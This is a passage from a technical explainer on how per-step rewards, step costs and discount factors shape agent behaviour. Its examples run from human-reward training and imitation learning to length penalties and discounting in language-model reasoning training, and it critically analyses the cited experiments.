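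The designer does not need to know ρ in advance, because the step cost can be set to the agent's current average reward and updated as that average changes. Suppose the agent currently uses the slow method, which averages 0.075 reward per step. With a step cost of 0.075, the quick method is worth 0.25 and the slow one 0, so the agent switches. Its average reward rises to 0.1, and raising the step cost to 0.1 does not change its choice of method.

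The time between attempts also matters. If the agent needs 10 steps to reset, both methods average 0.05 per step. If it needs 20, the slow method is better, averaging 0.0375 per step compared with 0.0333. Leaving out reset time therefore makes the step cost too high, which can favor hasty attempts.

### Changing the length of a step

A step cost applies to each decision, so its effect changes when the agent makes decisions more or less often. If each new step lasts d times as long as before, the designer should replace c with cd and γ with γ^d. Rewards for single events, such as reaching an exit, stay the same.

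One of Vasan and colleagues' wheeled robots made 10 decisions per second and their two arms made 25, all with γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per step. The effective horizon was therefore 10 seconds for the wheeled robot and 4 seconds for the arms, and the cost per second was 10 for the wheeled robot and 25 for the arms. An arm's step is d = 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 times as long as the wheeled robot's, so matching the wheeled robot's horizon and cost per second requires a step cost of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.99^0.4, or about 0.996. Changing the cost would not affect the best policy in their tasks, where reaching the target is the only way to end an episode. In a task with a second exit, leaving the cost at 1 when moving from 10 to 25 decisions per second would cut the break-even time to about 40% of its former length.

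The rule for the cost is exact without discounting and a good approximation when a step covers only a small part of the horizon. Otherwise, the designer should use

c(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

which leaves the implied terminal bonus unchanged. At γ = 0.99, halving the step length turns a cost of 0.04 into 0.02005, almost the same as the simple rule's 0.02. At γ = 0.9, making each step ten times as long gives 0.26, well below the simple rule's 0.4, because the later parts of the long step are already heavily discounted.

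## Per-step rewards that nobody chose: human feedback and learned rewards

In the corridor and the grid, a designer set the living reward. When people reward an agent by hand, or a program learns the reward from data, nobody chooses that number, but the rewards still have some average per step, b. In a task that can end, b works like any other living reward, so the agent should leave only for an exit worth more than b/(1−γ). A positive b therefore gives the agent a reason to stay, even if the task itself contains none, and a negative b gives it a reason to leave.

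### Trainers who reward more than they punish

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that people train with two keys, one for +1 and one for −1. A program learns to predict the reward a trainer would give for each action in each state, and the agent uses these predictions as its reward function. In the tasks, reaching the goal ended the episode.

People training an agent tend to press the positive key more often than the negative one. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. All but one gave more positive reward than negative, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

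With so much positive reward, some loop is likely to return the agent to where it started with a net gain, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. If a circuit averages +0.5 per step, the agent will prefer the goal only if the reward for stepping into it exceeds 0.5 at γ = 0, about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 no goal reward is large enough, because circling has an infinite return. A trainer whose key presses each add 1 to the reward can probably give 1.7 at the goal, but not 50.

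In their first experiment, Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 of the car trainers and ran a learning algorithm on each at 15 discount factors, stopping each attempt after 400 steps. At γ = 1, the agents for all 19 models ended with the worst possible score, as did 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The five agents they watched at γ = 1 were all going in circles. For every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the poor scores did not come from a failure to maximise the reward.

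The original trainers had taught agents with γ = 0 and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently, so in a second experiment 42 people each trained an agent that used one of five discount factors from the start. The maze had 30 squares and a shortest route of 19 moves, and each session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 1. Agents with γ = 0 did significantly better than those with γ = 0.9 or 1. Each group had only 7 to 10 people, however, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could be due to chance.

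Trainers adapted somewhat. Successful trainers gave relatively more punishment when γ was high, and one in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had much effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who mostly punished.

Setting γ = 0 worked best. Such an agent compares only immediate rewards, so raising all of them by the same amount does not change its choices. However, the trainer has to approve each correct move and cannot just mark the goal and let the agent find a route. Earlier projects had also discounted human reward heavily, usually with γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its weight.

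Knox and Stone later found a way to use a high γ. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they made the maze a continuing task by sending the agent from the goal straight back to the start. Rewards after the restart still counted towards actions before it, so reaching the goal no longer cut off reward. Performance was then generally high at every γ below 1, and Knox and Stone describe their γ = 0.99 agent as the first to learn successfully from human reward while looking far ahead. They also found evidence that a high γ helps a trainer convey where the goal is, so that the agent can cope when its usual route changes.

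This solution depended on thorough planning. In the small maze, the agent could update its value estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per step. When the researchers concentrated the updates on squares near the agent, as many algorithms do, performance fell even in the continuing task, which they also attribute to the positive rewards. The reason may be the same one that slows learning from a goal reward: all estimates started at zero, so squares where the agent had already collected reward looked better than squares it had not tried.

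### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

An imitation learner gets recordings of an expert instead of a reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, but programmers have used several formulas for it:

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
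|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D), always positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D, always negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1−D), either sign | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank single steps in the same order, but they assign different reward levels. Most implementations give zero reward after the episode ends, so the first formula pushes the agent to prolong the episode (survival bias) and the second pushes it to end the episode (termination bias).

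*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with a three-state task. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent can also step back from the second state to the first, and suppose it does so once before finishing. The best possible discriminator then assigns D = 1/2 to the move from the first state to the second, D = 2/3 to the move to the goal, and D = 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. Under the always-positive formula, those moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78, and the route with the detour has 2.44. The agent gains by not copying the expert, because the detour lets it collect the 0.69 twice. The expert's route has the higher return only when γ is below about 0.73.

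The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They trained an agent with an untrained discriminator that always gave D = 0.5, so the agent got the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent that learned to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on a task that rewards survival is therefore weak evidence of imitation, and training with a constant reward is an easy way to check.

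To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator rate the terminal state too. Their program adds steps in the terminal state to both the expert's recordings and the agent's, with a flag that marks them. The discriminator learns a reward r_end for these steps, and the last step of an episode is then worth

r(last step) + γ r_end/(1−γ)

Terminal steps get a high reward if the expert finishes its task while the agent wanders, because those steps are then typical of the expert, and a low reward if the expert stays upright while the agent keeps falling. Adding a constant to every reward, including r_end, now changes all returns by the same amount, as in any continuing task.

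This was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another, with 600 demonstrations by people using virtual-reality equipment. The agent failed completely with the always-positive formula and no terminal reward, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned quickly.

At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies r_end by 99, so an error of 0.1 in the learned reward changes the value of finishing by 9.9. Kostrikov and colleagues report that using the formula directly was much less stable than letting the value estimates build up step by step.

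*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) objects that one learned terminal reward covers every way of ending an episode, so an agent may learn that ending is good without learning which ending is good. It also points out that adding terminal steps requires modifying the environment, which isn't always possible.

Their alternative, which they call a neutral reward, is the third formula in the table. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives R for each expert action and −R for any other. An agent that loops must follow each expert action with a non-expert one, so its gains and losses nearly cancel, and completing the task is better at every γ. If non-expert actions earn 0 instead of −R, as under an always-positive reward, looping becomes better once γ exceeds 0.618.

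Jena and colleagues compared the rewards on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. Episodes in the other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the episode ends if the agent steps into lava. The table gives the share of test runs that succeeded.

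| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, D = 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Survival bias severely hurt performance here, while termination bias did limited harm. The always-negative reward succeeded in at least 83% of runs on every task, and on GoToDoor it trailed the neutral reward by 4 percentage points, or about two runs out of 60. In Empty, the agent could solve the task with just a constant negative reward and no demonstrations, the reverse of the Hopper result.

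The comparison with Discriminator-Actor-Critic is less secure. Jena and colleagues used three training runs per method and wrote their own version of that algorithm, which learned only from the agent's latest experience, whereas the original reuses old experience. All five tasks also reward finishing, so they don't show how well a neutral reward works on a task where the agent should survive. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned about this formula. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. The agent may then learn to end episodes early before it learns to imitate the expert.

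### A pair of tests for the sign of the bias

A task cannot reveal such a bias if the bias favors the correct behavior. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, therefore includes a matched pair. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until a ten-step limit or end the episode early by moving to a third state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An algorithm that always favors staying, or always favors leaving, passes one task and fails the other.

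In 15 runs each, two of three published implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Two research teams could therefore report opposite results for "GAIL" on the same task because of one line of code.

An algorithm that learned its reward from comparisons matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others, so it did not fail consistently in either direction. It compared stretches of behaviour of the same length, and in these tasks all such stretches have the same total reward. The comparisons therefore contained no information, and according to Freire and colleagues each agent kept the random reward function it started with.

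### The constant that comparisons leave open

In the usual method of learning from comparisons, a person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The program assumes that the choice depends on the total reward in each segment:

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(S₁ − S₂)))

where S₁ and S₂ are the two totals. It then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. If both segments have L steps, adding b to every reward raises both totals by bL. The difference S₁ − S₂ stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. However many comparisons the person makes, they cannot determine b.

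Suppose the person's true reward in the corridor with exits of +1 and −1 is −0.04 per step, without discounting. The agent should walk up to 50 steps to reach the +1 exit. A learned reward function that is 0.05 too high everywhere fits the comparisons just as well, but it gives +0.01 per step, so the agent never leaves. One that is 0.36 too low everywhere also fits, but it gives −0.40 per step, so the agent takes the −1 exit if the walk to the +1 exit is longer than 5 steps.

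*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what the program learns if people judge segments by regret, meaning how much a segment loses compared with the best possible behaviour, rather than by total reward. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and one segment moves two steps towards a goal while another moves two steps away from it. Both total −2, but most people would prefer the first.

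The program then learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. If it learned the advantages exactly, using them as rewards would do no harm. The best action would have a reward of 0 in every state, so an agent that always took it would be optimal at any γ.

But here too, comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine what constant is added to every step's value, and the estimates contain other errors. The best action in a state may have a value of +0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. If any loop then has a positive total, an undiscounted agent that treats these values as rewards never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, it always finishes, even in a task where it should keep going. An agent that picks the action with the highest value in its current state avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every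 value doesn't change which one is highest.

To test this account, Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on grids of at most ten squares, with artificial preferences based on regret. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs (7%). In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents performed close to optimally.

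Their remedy resembles the one in Discriminator-Actor-Critic. When an episode ends partway through a segment, the program fills the rest of the segment with zero-reward steps in the terminal state. Suppose the episode ends after the first step of one three-step segment but continues throughout another. Adding b to the reward for every ordinary step raises the first segment's total by b and the second's by 3b. The difference between the totals changes by 2b, so the person's choice between the segments carries information about b.

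In 30 random grids, this brought the learned value of the best action closer to zero, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary push towards or away from ending often remains. Their paper is inconsistent about the remedy's effect on behaviour. In the main text, they link poor performance without the extra steps to agents that treat the values as rewards, but in a figure caption they report the significant improvement for the other kind of agent. The main text's account fits the theory better, since a constant cannot affect an agent that only compares actions within a state.

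They also tried subtracting each state's highest value from all the values in that state, which made the two kinds of agent perform identically in 90 grids. They don't recommend this in practice, because it can change the optimal policy if people do judge by total reward.

The usual training of chat models mostly avoids this ambiguity. Knox and colleagues note that it treats each complete response as a single action and ignores later turns, which amounts to γ = 0 between turns. Adding a constant to every response's score then has no effect. If developers instead used the same scores to maximize the total over a whole conversation, a positive constant would favor longer conversations and a negative one shorter ones.

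### Making every episode the same length

A designer can object that none of this is necessary if every episode runs for the same number of steps, N, because every policy then collects the extra b exactly N times and the ranking stays the same, as in a continuing task. Fixed-length episodes are common in research on learned rewards, and Knox and colleagues suggest that poor results in tasks of varying length may be partly why.

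The objection is correct about the constant, but with a fixed episode length, the reward function must also rate what happens after the task is done. An agent that crosses the 4×3 grid in 7 moves has 93 steps left in a 100-step episode. If the learned reward is 0.02 per step lower for waiting at the goal than for pacing elsewhere, the agent loses 1.86 by waiting, which is more than a goal reward of 1. People therefore have to compare segments of waiting as well, and the agent spends most of its training time on steps nobody cares about.

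Giving the remaining steps a fixed reward of zero saves this effort but brings back the original problem, because the constant then applies only to the steps before the end. The remaining steps need a reward on the same scale as the earlier ones.

Some tasks also end by themselves, as when a robot breaks the glass it was supposed to pick up, and the simulation then needs a made-up continuation to fill the rest of the episode. If the designer later uses the learned reward for a task that ends when it is completed, the value of b again determines whether the agent has an incentive to finish, and training on fixed-length episodes will not have tested that value.

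## Length penalties and discounting in language-model training

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so researchers can treat the answer as an episode in which each token is a step. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics problems. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. As usual, the only reward comes at the end. When the model writes the token that ends the answer, or reaches the length limit, a program checks what it has written and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

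The model can end the episode at any step. In the corridor example, this is like always standing next to an exit whose value is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now.

Most developers do not discount. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) say the same of successful projects that treat each token as an action, in their paper on *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents. A discount factor of 0.99, which suits many robots, would be far too low here because it would shrink a reward of 1 for a correct 1,000-token answer to about 0.00004 as valued at the first token.

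With γ = 1, the expected return is the model's accuracy. A correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000, just as Sutton and Barto's maze robot earned +1 however late it escaped. But long answers use more computing time and memory, so developers have looked for ways to discourage them. They can discount the reward for a correct answer, or subtract a length penalty, which is a per-step cost for each token.

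### Discounting the reward for a correct answer

With a discount factor below 1, a correct answer of τ tokens earns γ^(τ−1) and a wrong answer still earns 0. Let p be the model's accuracy and L the average length of its correct answers. When γ is close to 1, γ^(τ−1) is close to 1 − (1−γ)(τ−1). Averaging over all answers gives

J ≈ p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

Ayoub and colleagues prove that the error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the length limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only if γ is at least 0.99993.

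Accuracy is the main term, and length enters through a small correction. Suppose a developer could choose among three models, each of which always writes correct answers of the same length:

| Model | Accuracy | Length of correct answers | Return at γ = 0.9999 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 0.724 | 0.294 |
| B | 80% | 600 | 0.753 | 0.439 |
| C | 70% | 200 | 0.686 | 0.574 |

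Model B beats model A at every γ between 0 and 1, because it is equally accurate and shorter. It beats model C only when γ is above about 0.99967. Below that, the 400 tokens model C saves outweigh its 10-point loss in accuracy.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that in this setting, every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. They also prove that such a policy exists if there are finitely many policies. The difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ, so it changes sign only a limited number of times, and the ranking of the two policies stays fixed above the last change.

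They conclude that, up to a point, there is no trade-off between accuracy and length. The theorem supports this only for tokens that add no accuracy. If another 5,000 tokens per answer would raise accuracy by a tenth of a point, the Blackwell optimal policy writes them.

The theorem also requires a finite number of policies, but a model in training can change by tiny amounts. There may always be a version that gives slightly shorter and slightly less accurate answers, and then any γ below 1 reduces accuracy somewhat. Ayoub and colleagues respond that a deployed model which always picks its most probable token has finitely many possible policies. However, training adjusts the version that picks tokens at random, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the Blackwell optimal policy. Their formula for how close to 1 γ must be depends on the number of possible token sequences,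 which makes the bound too close to 1 to be useful. In practice, they lower γ until accuracy on the training problems starts to fall.

### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues tested discounting with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model write several answers to each question and compares their rewards. They discounted only the reward for correctness, based on the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. When they counted the tokens in the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also used a KL penalty to keep each update small, because a model that changes too fast under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

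The table compares models that they trained with and without discounting, averaged over three training runs. MATH is a set of harder competition problems.

| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
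| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, gave 14% to 43% shorter answers on four other mathematics tests. Their changes in accuracy ranged from a 1.2-point fall to a 10-point rise. Some of these tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's 5.3-point gain there amounts to fewer than two more correct answers.

The researchers tried several discount factors for each model and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, kept the one that produced the shortest answers. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed for each model, but not that every γ near 1 preserves accuracy. In separate runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower discount factors reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

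### Charging for every token

A length penalty subtracts c for each token. The expected return is then

J = p − c·E[length]

The average length covers wrong answers as well as correct ones. If wrong answers average W tokens, the formula becomes

J = p − c·pL − c(1−p)W

Discounting with 1−γ = c gives almost the same expression without the last term. The reason is that a discounted correct answer can be rewritten as

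γ^(τ−1) = 1 − (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−2))

So discounting also acts as a per-token penalty that starts at 1−γ and slowly falls, but does not apply if the answer is wrong.

The refund makes little difference on easy questions and a great deal on hard ones. Suppose the model can make a short or a long attempt at each of two questions:

| Attempt | Chance of being correct | Tokens | Discounted, γ = 0.9999 | Penalty, c = 0.0001 |
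|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, short | 90% | 200 | 0.882 | 0.88 |
| Easy question, long | 99% | 800 | 0.914 | 0.91 |
| Hard question, short | 5% | 200 | 0.049 | 0.03 |
| Hard question, long | 30% | 8,000 | 0.135 | −0.50 |

Both methods favor the long attempt at the easy question. On the hard question, discounting still favors the long attempt, while the length penalty favors a quick guess that is wrong 95% of the time. Under the penalty, an 8,000-token attempt is better than giving up immediately only if it has more than an 80% chance of success. A step cost causes the same quitting in any task that the agent can end without penalty.

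Ayoub and colleagues state that a small per-step cost is equivalent to discounting in this setting. This is correct for accuracy, because a small enough penalty also ranks the most accurate of finitely many policies first, but the two methods can break ties differently. Suppose two models are both 50% accurate. One writes 400 tokens when right and 2,000 when wrong, and the other always writes 500. Discounting favors the first because its correct answers are shorter, while the penalty favors the second because it averages 500 tokens per answer instead of 1,200. The two methods would agree if every answer were eventually correct, as in the earlier tasks, which ended only when the agent reached the goal.

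Applying a length penalty to wrong answers can be reasonable. They use as much computing time as correct ones, so a developer who wants to reduce the total may prefer the behavior this penalty encourages. The risk is that the model stops working through questions it could have learned to solve.

### Penalties on wrong answers and collapse

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO for 1,200 steps under different length rewards. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. Wrong answers had a separate length term with a weight, β, of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, using 5,553 tokens per answer.

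| Weight β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.0%, 2,977 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| 0, another run | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 67.8%, 970 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.4%, 1,005 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 tokens | 62.8%, 832 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 tokens | 82.8%, 1,812 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

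Every run with a non-zero weight collapsed, meaning length and accuracy fell sharply and stayed low. A weight of 0.01 was enough to cause this, and the run with the largest weight collapsed last. If the penalty worked like an ordinary step cost, a weight ten times smaller should have had a much weaker effect.

GRPO's treatment of rewards offers an explanation. For each question, Lee and colleagues had the model write 16 answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. To see what the division does, take a smaller group of four answers, all wrong, with a penalty of β times the fraction of the length limit that each answer uses:

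| Fraction of limit used | Reward, β = 0.10 | Reward, β = 0.01 | Score after division, either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.010 | −0.001 | +1.34 |
| 0.2 | −0.020 | −0.002 | +0.45 |
| 0.3 | −0.030 | −0.003 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | −0.040 | −0.004 | −1.34 |

Cutting the weight from 0.10 to 0.01 makes both the differences and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the weight cancels out and the smaller one pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers as hard as the larger one. The scores would also be the same if the four answers were 2,500, 2,501, 2,502 and 2,503 tokens long.

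Dividing by the standard deviation scales the rewards. Scaling leaves the best policy unchanged when every reward in the task gets the same multiplier, but here each group gets its own. A group whose answers differ only slightly in length gets a very large multiplier, so these trivial differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers in another group.

As the lengths become more alike, the scores stay bounded but don't shrink toward zero. Lee and colleagues mistakenly argue that the scores grow without limit. Their own calculation for two answers gives scores of exactly 1 and −1, however close the lengths are, and in a group of 16 no score can exceed about 3.9.

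The weight cancels only when all the answers are wrong. If the group also contains 12 correct answers alongside the four wrong ones, the gap between right and wrong sets the standard deviation to about 0.44. The shortest and longest wrong answers then differ in score by about 0.07 with a weight of 0.10 and by about 0.007 with a weight of 0.01. In the all-wrong group, they differ by 2.7.

How often all-wrong groups occur depends on the questions. Lee and colleagues calculate that a question with a 20% success rate produces an all-wrong group 2.8% of the time, and that one with a 70% success rate almost never does. But a model can also average 70% by always solving 70% of the questions and never solving the rest, in which case 30% of groups are all wrong.

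The same cancellation happens when every answer in a group is correct. The rewards then differ only because of length, so a brevity bonus of 0.003 has the same effect as one of 0.3. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will be correct 44% of the time. This could explain how a run collapsed even with β = 0.

Discounting has the same weakness if the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation. For correct answers of 100 to 400 tokens, the divided scores are almost the same at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9999, so moving γ closer to 1 does little to reduce the pressure for brevity in all-correct groups. Ayoub and colleagues' theorem is about the return itself, so it does not rule this out.

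### Did the penalty on wrong answers cause the collapse?

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Four of the five runs collapsed, and the one that didn't was one of the two with β = 0. Even if β had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that the one remaining run had β = 0.

The printed formula also conflicts with the paper's analysis. It subtracts β(1 − ℓ/L) from the reward of a wrong answer, where ℓ is the answer's length and L is now the length limit. An answer that fills the limit loses nothing, and a very short one loses almost β. The formula therefore favors longer wrong answers, whereas the analysis assumes a loss of βℓ, which favors shorter ones. If the training code matches the printed formula, the three runs collapsed even though the term for wrong answers favored longer ones.

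Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six methods without it. This is a larger difference, but the methods also vary in other ways. The paper's formula for one of the eight, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. By that formula, GRPO-LEAD, which fell to 55.8% on MATH-500, is another case of collapse without a length penalty on wrong answers.

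The clearest test of an ordinary length penalty is GRPO+LP, which multiplies the fraction of the 8,192-token limit that each answer uses by 0.3 and subtracts the result from its reward, or about 0.00004 per token. After 400 steps, the model scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with 3,279 tokens per answer. By step 1,200, its score had fallen to 68.0%, with 561 tokens per answer.

This was a bad result even under the length-penalized reward. Applying the formula to the MATH-500 figures gives the model a score of about 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200, compared with 0.68 before training. The scores are approximate because they come from test problems and the token counts include the final response as well as the reasoning. But they suggest that the reward function did not favor the collapsed model and that the problem was in how the algorithm learned. Dividing by the standard deviation is a plausible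 cause. A run with the same penalty and no division would test this, but Lee and colleagues kept the division in all their comparisons.

### When the reward itself favors short guesses

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produced a different kind of collapse. Its method records the shortest correct answer the model has given to each training question. A new correct answer earns the full reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the record, and a reduced reward if it is longer than that. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. The method also divides by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation.

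They tried several values for the reduced reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. AIME24 is a set of difficult contest problems from 2024.

| Reward for a correct but long answer | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.92% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
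| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |

The reward itself explains this result. Suppose the model once guessed an answer correctly in 50 tokens, and guesses are right 5% of the time, while careful work takes 1,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. If long correct answers earn 0, careful work has an expected reward of 0 and guessing has 0.05. If they earn 0.5, the expected reward for careful work rises to 0.4. In general, a short method has the higher expected reward when its success rate, divided by the long method's, exceeds the reduced reward. At a reduced reward of 0.3, it must succeed more than 30% as often as the long method, and at 0.7, more than 70% as often. Accuracy on both tests rises with the reduced reward, as this predicts.

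A strict limit doesn't always have this effect. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which also gives zero reward to any answer over a length limit and tightens the limit in stages. Bian and colleagues list it among methods that cut length with little loss of accuracy. Developers choose ThinkPrune's limit, whereas in ExpThink a single lucky guess can permanently set a very low threshold for a question.

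### Penalties that worked

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) shortened answers without a collapse in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. They gave correct answers a bonus inversely proportional to a power of their length and gave wrong answers 0. In one of their illustrations, the bonus is 4 divided by the square root of the length. Under that formula, cutting a correct answer from 400 tokens to 200 earns another 0.083, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 earns only 0.008. The pressure to shorten answers is therefore strongest on questions that need little work. Their algorithm compares each answer with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation, so training preserves these differences.

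They trained on 3,200 questions from GSM8K, with three runs per setting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate on all three tests and used 15% to 43% fewer tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model's average answer on GSM8K shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. Its accuracy on AIME24 rose from 54.7% to 55.7%. An earlier method that standardises lengths within each group reduced the same model's AIME24 accuracy to 48.7%. This fits the suspicion about division, although the two methods differ in other details.

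However, dividing by the standard deviation does not always lead to collapse. When Bian and colleagues restored this step in their method with a reduced reward of 0.5, the model scored 35.4% on AIME24 and wrote longer answers than with their own version. Ayoub and colleagues also used GRPO, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and found no loss of accuracy at the discount factors they selected.

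Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and reduces the bonus whenever training accuracy drops. In the one run they report, the model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 while cutting its token count by 62%, to 2,134. But on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The bonus may not account for the whole reduction in length, because GRPO with no length term shortened answers by 26% at unchanged accuracy.

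These results suggest that even a penalty with a small weight can put strong pressure on a model when the algorithm rescales rewards within each group. They don't support the broader claim that any penalty applied to wrong answers destroys a model. Lee and colleagues tested a single small model, mostly with one run per setting, and they say larger models may behave differently.

### Agents that take several turns

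An agent that searches the web or runs code writes many responses before it finishes, so a developer can penalize each response instead of each token. Many projects treat the whole interaction as a single action, which leaves no later steps to discount. Liu and colleagues instead treat each response as one step and discount between responses.

They tested this on a game in which the agent must find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range. It needs at most six guesses and 4.9 on average. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with γ = 0.9 learned binary search. In the example they give for γ = 0.999, the agent used all ten guesses and repeated a number.

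Binary search is the best strategy at both discount factors, so the difference must come from learning. At γ = 0.9, success on the fifth guess is worth 0.66 and success on the tenth 0.39. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 0.996 and 0.991, so the algorithm gains very little from a faster game. Ayoub and colleagues' theorem supports discount factors close to 1 because they protect accuracy, but a factor too close to 1 may not shorten anything.

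A discount factor of 0.9 is less extreme than it looks, because it applies once per turn. If each response had 500 tokens, it would correspond to about 0.9998 per token.

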